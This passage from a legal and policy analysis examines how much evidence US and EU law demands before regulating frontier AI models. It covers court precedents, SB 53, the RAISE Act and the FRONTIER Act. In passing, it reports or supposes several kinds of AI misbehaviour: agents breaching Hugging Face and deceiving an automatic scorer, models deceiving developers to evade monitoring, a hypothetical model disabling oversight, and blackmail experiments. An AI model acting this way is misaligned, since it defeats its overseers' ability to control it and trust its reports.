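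Under the Benzene test, an agency must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists, but the harm itself can be very unlikely. In the earlier example, the risk is probably 0.1% but might be 20%, and averages about 2%. A regulator that treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as significant and acts on the average would lose under the three justices' test, because the risk is probably below 1%. A legislature that wants its agency to act on the average has to write that into the statute.

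A legislature can also reverse the burden of proof. Stevens's opinion faulted OSHA for doing so on its own, but noted that Congress had done so for some toxic substances by requiring the party that opposed a rule to prove safety. The first version of SB 1047 did much the same for frontier models through its positive safety determination.

An agency may be able to regulate AI without reliable probabilities of catastrophe. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote OSHA needed, wrote that when no known method can produce a reasonable number, an agency may rely on the weight of expert opinion. Stevens's opinion also suggested that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit to check whether its assumptions were right. A later dispute over cotton dust shows the difference between limiting exposure and requiring monitoring. According to the Justice Department, the Labor Secretary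 found too little evidence of significant risk in cottonseed mills to lower the exposure limit there, but the medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to gather better evidence. The argument for requiring disclosure and testing first in AI regulation is similar.

### Acting on suggestive evidence

A differently worded statute may let an agency act sooner. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. Such proof was difficult because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, and nobody could isolate the effect of exhaust fumes.

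In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted five to four to uphold the agency's limits on lead in gasoline. The court reasoned that a hurricane can endanger people even if it never reaches them, so a law against danger must allow action before harm occurs. Because danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, an agency may act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm", even if that harm is not probable.

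Although no single study settled the question, the court let the EPA draw conclusions from suggestive studies, trends and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not from "hunches or wild guesses". Most of the evidence discussed earlier, such as small trials and laboratory experiments, falls between these descriptions. But the EPA had a stronger starting point than an AI regulator would. Everyone accepted that lead is poisonous in high doses, that people can absorb it from the air, and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. The dispute was mainly about how much harm resulted.

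*Ethyl* also bears on the demand for proof of marginal risk. The manufacturers argued that the EPA could regulate lead from exhaust only if it was dangerous by itself. The court imagined a person with 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from food and another 30 from the air. Neither amount alone would be a threat, but 60 would be. The EPA could regulate the airborne lead if it significantly increased the total. By the same reasoning, an agency could act on a model that adds substantially to an existing danger, even if the model would be harmless without an attacker's other tools. The agency would still have to show that the model's contribution was significant.

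Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* describes the deep disagreement behind the close vote. A three-judge panel of the same court had earlier thrown out the rule, finding that the EPA had used the wrong legal standard and, according to the Reporter, that its evidence would have been insufficient anyway. The full court then reached the opposite result on the same evidence, which suggests that the choice of judges can matter as much as the wording of the test.

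### Predictions, and the end of *Chevron*

Courts are especially reluctant to second-guess an agency's scientific predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant environmental effect (CaseBriefsCo, *Baltimore Gas And Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*). A lower court objected that this left no room to consider the uncertainty (McChesney, *Vermont Yankee Revisited*, 1983). The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by eight votes to none (*Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, 1983). Its key reason was that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should be at their most deferential (Ballotpedia, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*).

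The commission had predicted safety, so this deference does not favour precaution. The same deference would protect an agency whether it found frontier models safe enough or dangerous. *Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law review article, criticises the approach as "super-deferential" and argues that deciding how much proof to require mixes technical judgments with ethical choices. This objection is serious because an engineer may know how often a model resists shutdown but has no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable.

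An agency does not always need its own study. The law firm Severson summarises a more recent Supreme Court decision that let the Federal Communications Commission relax limits on owning television stations. The commission had asked the public for data on how the change would affect minority and female ownership, received none, and made a reasonable prediction from the limited evidence it had. That precedent would help an AI regulator whose requests for test results went unanswered.

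Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision left in place deferential review of agencies' factual findings and policy choices.

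If Congress told an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" from frontier models, a judge would now decide independently whether that phrase covered, say, a model used only inside the company. After settling the agency's powers, the judge would still give considerable deference to its prediction about the model. *Ethyl* shows how legal interpretation and prediction can overlap, because the court gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". Courts can no longer safely rely on that deference, but the *Ethyl* court also thought the EPA's reading was correct, so the result could well be the same today. Congress can reduce the uncertainty by stating that an agency may act before harm occurs and by defining the risk. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on judicial review, so it does not control how state courts review state agencies.

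### When the rule restricts speech

California lost a U.S. Supreme Court case about unproven danger, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The state had banned selling or renting violent video games to children, and the industry sued before the law took effect. The Court held that video games are protected speech and that the ban depended on their content. California therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a restriction narrowly designed to serve it.

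The state admitted it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children. It asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction of such a link, which was based on competing psychological studies. The Court refused because the studies showed correlation at most and found only small effects. The same evidence would have been enough under rational-basis review.

This was a demanding standard even for a speech case. *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence* reports that the Court had never before used the phrase "direct causal link" in one. Smith and Fallow (2011) contrast the standard with the Court's earlier decision to uphold limits on selling magazines with nude pictures to children, although, according to the studies, no causal link had been demonstrated. They also note that the Court has sometimes told judges to give substantial deference to Congress's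 predictions in speech cases. How far *Brown* extends beyond bans on particular content is uncertain.

Frontier AI laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and compelling speech can also violate the First Amendment. Courts are most lenient when a business must give customers factual, uncontroversial information about its own product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), that requirement usually survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. But in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court said that a compelled disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real, not purely hypothetical", and blocked a California law on notices in pregnancy centres.

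Under rational-basis review, a legislature may ban an ordinary product on speculation. Yet if it takes the milder step of ordering the maker to publish a warning, it may have to show that the harm is more than hypothetical. Laboratory results, the 2025 trials and the breach of Hugging Face should be enough to show this for some AI dangers, but a law aimed only at human extinction would be harder to defend.

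Courts also consider what a law makes a company write. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that parts of two of the state's internet laws probably violated the First Amendment. One required companies to report on how their online services might harm children, which the court thought made them give opinions on a disputed subject. The other, which X Corp. challenged, required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

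A developer could cite these rulings against a duty to publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk, which is partly an opinion. The state could answer that the report, like a drug label, concerns the safety of the developer's own product, not how the developer treats other people's speech. The developer's case would be weaker against a duty to publish test scores, computing power or incidents, because these are facts. Letting companies report to a regulator in confidence would protect trade secrets but may not end the free-speech dispute, since the child-safety reports also went to the state rather than the public.

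No court appears to have decided a First Amendment challenge to a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Even disclosure requirements, the least burdensome kind of AI regulation, carry some legal risk. In the nearest case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over a different California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets. The same month, in an order against state AI laws, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information.

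### The rise and fall of worst-case analysis

American law has already tried requiring officials to write about hypothetical catastrophes. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations for cases in which important information was missing and too costly or impossible to obtain. An agency that wanted to proceed anyway had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

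Courts enforced the requirement that agencies analyze worst cases. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, Texas, before approving a port project there. That scenario had a physical basis, since tankers do sink and the amount of oil on board was known. But for many projects an analyst can imagine something still worse, and the regulation did not say where to stop. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that agencies were spending time on speculation that did not help anyone make decisions.

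The Council on Environmental Quality replaced its requirement for a worst-case analysis in 1986. Agencies now had to disclose what they did not know, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on "pure conjecture" and stayed within reason. The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) and held that the National Environmental Policy Act itself did not require a worst-case analysis.

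The 1986 test is a sensible model for AI because a scenario needs support to pass it but need not have happened before. The paperclip thought experiment alone would fail. A scenario in which agents break out of a test and damage other companies' systems would pass easily after July 2026. A scenario in which they go on to kill thousands of people would have credible support for its first steps and much less for its last ones. An analyst could assess each step separately, which is more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole scenario.

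The environmental rules governed only what agencies had to study, so an agency could describe a possible catastrophe and still approve the project. The test is therefore a better precedent for a duty to assess AI risks than for a ban. It has also lost its original legal force. In November 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit said that the Council never had the power to issue binding regulations, and in 2025 the Council withdrew them all on President Trump's instructions. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but each agency now follows its own procedures.

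### The European test

European Union law has a more explicit rule about hypothetical risks. In 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. It feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines less effective. Nobody had proved this would happen, and the EU's scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health.

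The manufacturer sued, and the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). It held that the authorities did not have to wait until the harm occurred or the science was conclusive. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". They needed adequate evidence of the danger in the scientific data available at the time, and a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. The Council could depart from its committee's advice, but only for reasons of comparable scientific quality.

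The EU court's test resembles the one in *Ethyl*, which separates suggestive evidence from wild guesses. It contrasts more sharply with *Beach*, because the EU court applied its test to a measure adopted by national governments, while under *Beach* an American legislature regulating business could have acted on speculation.

### One ban under each test

Suppose a California statute lets a state agency bar the release of any model that "presents a significant risk of mass casualties". Researchers tell a new model from Halden, the invented developer, to achieve a goal at all costs, and it disables a simulated oversight program in 12 of 100 runs. The agency then adopts a rule that no developer may release a model that has done this until the developer proves it safe. Small changes to the rule would alter its chances in court:

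| Version of the rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The legislature puts the ban in a statute | Stands, unless a court treats release as protected speech |
| The agency relies on the demonstration alone | Falls |
| The agency delays release for 90 days, with findings on how often the behaviour occurs and how it could kill people | Probably stands |
| The agency makes Halden publish the test results | Probably stands |
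| The agency makes Halden publish its opinion of the chance of catastrophe | Uncertain |
| An EU authority bans the model on the demonstration alone | Probably falls |

The agency's original rule has two defects. It makes the developer prove safety, which reverses the burden of proof without statutory permission, as OSHA did. It also lacks a finding that connects the laboratory behaviour to mass casualties. California law requires substantial evidence that a regulation is necessary. Expert opinion counts as evidence, but an expert has to give an opinion on that connection.

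The 12% rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI found a hundredfold fall when it reran its hacking exercises under ChatGPT's normal conditions. A similar fall would leave Halden's model disabling oversight in about 0.12% of tasks, or 1,200 times in a million. That might still be alarming, but the agency would need evidence about what the model could access once nobody was overseeing it, because 1,200 failures by a model that controlled only a calendar would not threaten mass casualties.

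Better findings could justify a temporary bar. Independent testers might reproduce the behaviour in realistic settings, and security experts might explain how it could disable a power grid and why existing safeguards would miss it. Under *Ethyl*, the agency could then cite the severity of the harm as a reason to act on a modest probability. A short delay for further tests is also easier to defend on incomplete evidence than a permanent ban. In an earlier case discussed in *Ethyl*, a mining company's waste might have caused cancer, and the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was uncertain.

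If Halden planned to publish the model's weights, it would also argue that the ban censored speech. Courts have held that computer code can be speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) an appeals court applied a less demanding test to a law aimed at what a program does. That test requires the government to show that the harm is real and not merely conjectural, but it does not require the causal proof that *Brown* did. The agency could reasonably argue that it was regulating what the model can do, not the ideas its weights might express. If a judge disagreed and applied *Brown*, the laboratory demonstration would almost certainly not be enough, even with the better findings, because nobody could yet show that releasing such a model causes mass deaths.

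## How much evidence current laws and bills demand for each duty

American courts would let legislatures impose most duties on AI developers with very little proof of danger. Legislators have mainly used that freedom to require disclosure. The frontier model laws passed in California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on published plans and reports. Congress has passed no such law, but several federal proposals include a power to stop a model based on evidence about that model.

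### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 omits the earlier bill's ban on release, annual audit and duty to build a shutdown capability. It took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The July 2025 draft had set the casualty threshold at 100 people. The model must have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control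 of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk rules out far-fetched dangers but sets no minimum probability, so a court would have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths is "material". This vagueness does less harm than it would have in SB 1047, because under SB 53 the definition mostly determines what a company has to write about, and a company that is unsure can write more.

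Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risk from using its models internally. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

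A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A large developer can therefore no longer loosen its rules quietly, although this requirement would not have stopped Anthropic from rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. It sends summaries about internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, normally every three months.

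Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The state has to prove that a large developer failed to publish or report something, broke its own framework or made a false statement. It does not have to prove that anyone was harmed or that the model was dangerous. This is close to what Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024.

### Incidents and deceptive models

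A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents count only if someone has already been hurt. For example, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Anthropic's blackmail experiment would not count, because its designers built the scenario to produce misconduct. Excluding such evaluations addresses much of the criticism that Summerfield and colleagues made of these experiments.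 It also means that researchers do not have to report their own successful tests as emergencies.

California's list of reportable incidents is narrow enough that a lawyer could plausibly have advised OpenAI that it did not have to report the breach of Hugging Face, the most serious incident yet known. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured. The agents also used deception, and the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception might not have applied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But most of the deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, so OpenAI could have argued that it was not directed against the company's controls.

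SB 53 demands the most proof from a company accused of punishing a whistleblower. An employee whose job is to manage catastrophic risks may report a "specific and substantial danger" with only reasonable cause to believe it exists. If the employee later shows that the report probably contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Reversing the burden of proof is sensible here because the company holds the records that would explain a dismissal.

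### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

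Illinois's SB 315, which passed in July 2026, requires outside audits in addition to published plans and incident reports. California relies on the company's own account of whether it has followed its framework, unless an employee or the Attorney General discovers otherwise. An auditor can check that account without anyone first suspecting a violation.

Even disclosure requirements can meet strong opposition. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. But in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

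The EU AI Act goes further than any American state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk means broad harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, but it has to supply the evidence.

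The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal would need much better evidence than the duty to test does. Under the *Pfizer* judgment on antibiotics in animal feed, EU authorities cannot act against a purely hypothetical risk.

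### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four other House members on July 23, 2026 (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026). Every company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model. It would also have to report a loss of control or a theft of weights within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt, a requirement that would clearly have covered the breach of Hugging Face.

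Larger companies would have further duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an annual audit of any frontier developer that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A company with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company that followed an inadequate framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the verification.

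Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. That is an advantage because tests in this field go out of date within months. But private organisations chosen by the developers would have to decide how probable a catastrophe is, a question that legislators found too hard. A verifier could lose its licence if its judgements proved wrong, which gives it a reason to be careful, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct.

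The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The finding must be in writing and state its factual basis. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require the full finding and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

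"Imminent" is a weaker condition in this bill than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Read literally, a risk that exists now meets this definition even if the harm is years away. A court might require more, because otherwise "imminent" adds almost nothing. The uncertainty matters because the whole power depends on this definition.

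### Other federal proposals

Anthropic's draft bill sets a stricter test. The company confirmed on October 16, 2026, that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and near danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, adds that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

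The two bills differ partly in whether a model stays available while a halt is disputed. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the model first and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until a judge agrees to halt it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

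The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar a company from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless it took part in a federal testing programme and gave officials the information they requested. The company would not have to show that its model had passed. Solender reported that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation.

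That month, other Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would revive SB 1047's standard of reasonable care but put the burden of proof on the developer. The draft would also let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

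The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, and companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. It therefore might not have applied to the breach of Hugging Face, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

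None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. The original bill would displace the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

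### The duties compared

| Duty | What triggers it | Who must prove what | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and test summaries (SB 53) | Training above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The state proves that a document is missing or false, or that the company broke its plan | The company can change its plan if it explains why, but nobody can take back published information |
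| Report incidents (SB 53, FRONTIER Act) | An event on a list | The developer decides whether the event qualifies, and the government proves a failure to report | The developer can amend its report |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Usually training above 10^25 operations | The developer shows that it has done this, or that its model poses no systemic risk | The Commission can reconsider the model's classification |
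| Take part in federal testing (Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill) | Training above 10^26 operations | The developer shows that it took part | The company can release the model once it complies |
| Undergo an audit of compliance (FRONTIER Act) | Revenue and AI spending | An auditor reports whether the company followed its own plan | A later audit can correct mistakes, but the company cannot recover the cost |
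| Undergo a judgement of whether safeguards are adequate (FRONTIER Act) | Much higher revenue and AI spending | A licensed verifier decides whether the benefits outweigh the risk | The verifier can revise its opinion |
| Shut down after an incident (AI Kill Switch Act) | A covered incident outside testing | Homeland Security shows that such an incident occurred | The department can lift its order |
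| Halt temporarily (FRONTIER Act) | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary justifies the order | The order expires after 45 or 90 days |
| Halt by court order (Anthropic's draft) | A foreseeable, near-term risk above the stated figures | The Commerce Department persuades a judge | The judge can lift the order |

Current laws and bills demand more evidence for heavier duties, though unevenly. A company has to publish, test and submit to audits because of its size, before anyone knows whether its model is dangerous. All the powers to stop a model require an event or a finding.

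### One unclear result under these rules

The small trial by Halden, the hypothetical developer, could not rule out that its model seriously helps novices make a biological weapon. Suppose Halden has grown large enough for every rule in the table to apply.

SB 53 would require Halden to follow its own framework. If the framework requires stronger safeguards whenever Halden cannot rule out serious help, Halden would have to add them or risk a fine. If it requires them only after a test has shown serious help, Halden could release the model as it is. Either way, Halden would have to publish a summary of the result. It could redact details that might help an attacker, and the state would not automatically receive the full version. Under the FRONTIER Act, the unredacted report would go to the Commerce Department.

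The EU rules would require more. Because they cover possible systemic risks, Halden would have to respond to an unclear result by investigating further or reducing the risk, and be able to show the Commission that it had done so.

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to roughly quantify the danger. Suppose it estimated a 10% chance that the model gives serious help and, if it does, a 1% chance of an attack costing $100 billion. The expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $100 million. If the model's expected benefits were $2 billion, they would be twenty times the expected loss, and Halden would pass.

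This shows a weakness in the verifier's test. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would halve the risk and so prevent $50 million in expected losses. Under Judge Hand's formula, Halden would be negligent if it left the safeguard out. But the verifier wouldn't recommend it, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk and the verifier recommends only the changes needed to reach that point. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger it can pose and still pass. The Commerce Department could perhaps close this gap when it sets minimum requirements for frameworks.

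The Commerce Secretary could order another assessment at any time through the Under Secretary for AI Security, a post the bill creates. A halt would be harder to justify, because "we cannot rule it out" is a weak basis for finding that a risk is present and material. A provisional order might stand, but it would expire after 45 days, probably too soon for a better trial to finish. The best trial so far, by Hong and colleagues, gave its participants eight weeks in the laboratory, 11 days longer than the order would last. A final order would last long enough, but the Secretary could not issue one without the full finding, and the trial would be run to provide evidence for that finding.

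Anthropic's draft would almost certainly leave Halden's model available. A judge would want evidence of a near-term danger, and the trial provides no evidence about whether anyone is planning an attack. The AI Kill Switch Act would not authorise an order either, since no incident has occurred.

In this case, American law provides for publication and, if Congress acts, may also provide for a halt. No state law or published federal bill plainly requires a developer to add safeguards when its test results are unclear. Companies' own frameworks may require them, and the Senate's proposed duty of care might too, since Halden would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps in response to the result. Yet extra safeguards are probably the most sensible response, because they cost far less than a halt and reduce the danger more than publishing a summary.

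### Whether heavier duties should need stronger evidence

The best reason to demand more evidence for a heavier duty is that imposing one by mistake does more harm, but the harm from a halt depends on how long it lasts. A company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold earns an average of about $4.6 million a day over three years. If all of that came from one model, a 45-day halt would cost the company about $205 million, and its customers would lose something too.

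If a halt costing $205 million would prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is worth ordering when the chance of that disaster is above about 0.2%. For a $1 billion loss, the least property damage the bill covers, the chance would have to exceed about 20%. A legislature concerned with expected losses would therefore require a probability a hundred times higher for the smaller loss. The emergency power does not explicitly adjust the required probability to the size of the harm. The same wording applies to a risk that 51 people will be seriously injured and to a risk that millions will die, although a judge might more readily treat a small chance of the larger harm as "material".

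It makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a short delay before an open release than for a long ban, because the government can lift the delay but nobody can undo the release. None of the federal proposals described here sets a lower standard for such a delay.

The heaviest restriction on frontier models in 2026 rested on little published evidence. In June, the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models, without first having to persuade a judge that they posed an imminent danger. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA. A statute with a demanding test protects developers only if officials cannot use other powers to impose the same restriction.

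### Imminent danger and the risk of misuse

A requirement of imminent danger could prevent the government from acting until it is too late. Karnofsky's proposed tripwire for biological weapons involves a novice with $50,000 and six months. If a company publishes the weights of a model that can guide such a person, the attack might come half a year later or more. The harm would not be imminent on the day of release, but that day would be the last good opportunity to prevent it. By the time the danger was imminent, a court order against the developer would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

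Cyberattacks raise a different problem because a group of agents might go from harmless to destructive within hours, as OpenAI's nearly did over a weekend in July. An official who waited for signs of an impending attack might not have time to prepare a court filing. Anthropic's draft gives outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, about as long as OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

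Legislators could answer much of this objection by defining a harm as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is near. A planned open release would then qualify even if any attack was months away. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "present or impending" risk may already allow this reading, though a company would surely dispute it.

People who want a strict test reply that officials would misuse a power to halt models on weak evidence. Almost any capable model could help someone do harm, so an official who needed only a plausible danger could stop whichever model he liked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models four months later. The company also benefits from rules that make its products harder to suspend, so lawmakers should not treat its draft as neutral advice, but that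 interest does not make its argument weaker.

Officials may also fail to use such a power when they should, and a stricter standard of evidence would not make them investigate. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions about a firm suspected of smuggling chips, according to Lau and colleagues. The allegation is unproven, and a department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. Still, both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would make the same department the only body that could move to halt a model for imminent danger.

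The fear of misuse supports procedural limits better than it supports waiting until harm is near. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would need written reasons and would expire automatically. They would go before a court if the developer objected, and Congress would receive a copy of each one. These limits would make a mistaken or malicious order public and temporary, but a company might still never recover six weeks of sales lost to a rival. Allowing a short initial halt on modest evidence, with a stricter standard for any extension, would reduce that damage while leaving time for further testing. The bill comes close to this, although its 45 days are too short for a thorough biology trial.

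Its exclusive-means clause allows federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders, but an administration could avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as export policy. Anthropic's draft is broader because it would forbid every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

### What compliance has cost so far

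Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would stop companies from training frontier models in California, drive firms out of the state and cripple open research. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of its total cost to developers, and the available evidence is indirect.

Much of the evidence suggests that the cost is small for the companies with the most duties. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law accepts the system cards they usually release with new models. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to one. Anthropic and OpenAI kept developing and releasing frontier models through 2026, and the interruptions came from federal export controls and the companies' own safety problems.

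Anthropic also wrote in June 2026, after five months under SB 53, that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law. This suggests that the company did not find California's rules ruinous. But Anthropic had supported similar rules before, and it may have wanted its rivals to carry the same burden. Its draft bill would override some of the state laws it had defended, though the bill borrows some language from California's law.

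The predictions about SB 1047 may still have been right, because SB 53 leaves out the duties that opponents feared most and places no special limits on publishing a model's weights. The experience since January is good evidence that large developers can operate under a disclosure law, but it reveals little about the effects of a ban or a new standard of care. It also can't show how many startups or university projects would have avoided California under a stricter law.

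Audits will be the next test of how much compliance costs. If outside audits cost a company $5 million a year, that would be about 1.5% of AI spending for a developer at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold (equivalent to $333 million a year) and 0.15% for one at the higher threshold. The $5 million is an assumption, because the licensed verifiers do not exist yet. Under the bill, the deadline for verification would start to run only once the government had licensed a verifier able to take on a client. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers.

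The benefits of SB 53 are as poorly measured as its costs. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised information about reported incidents in January 2027. Because companies must report most losses of control only if someone is hurt, few reports might mean either that models behaved well or that companies did not have to report what went wrong.
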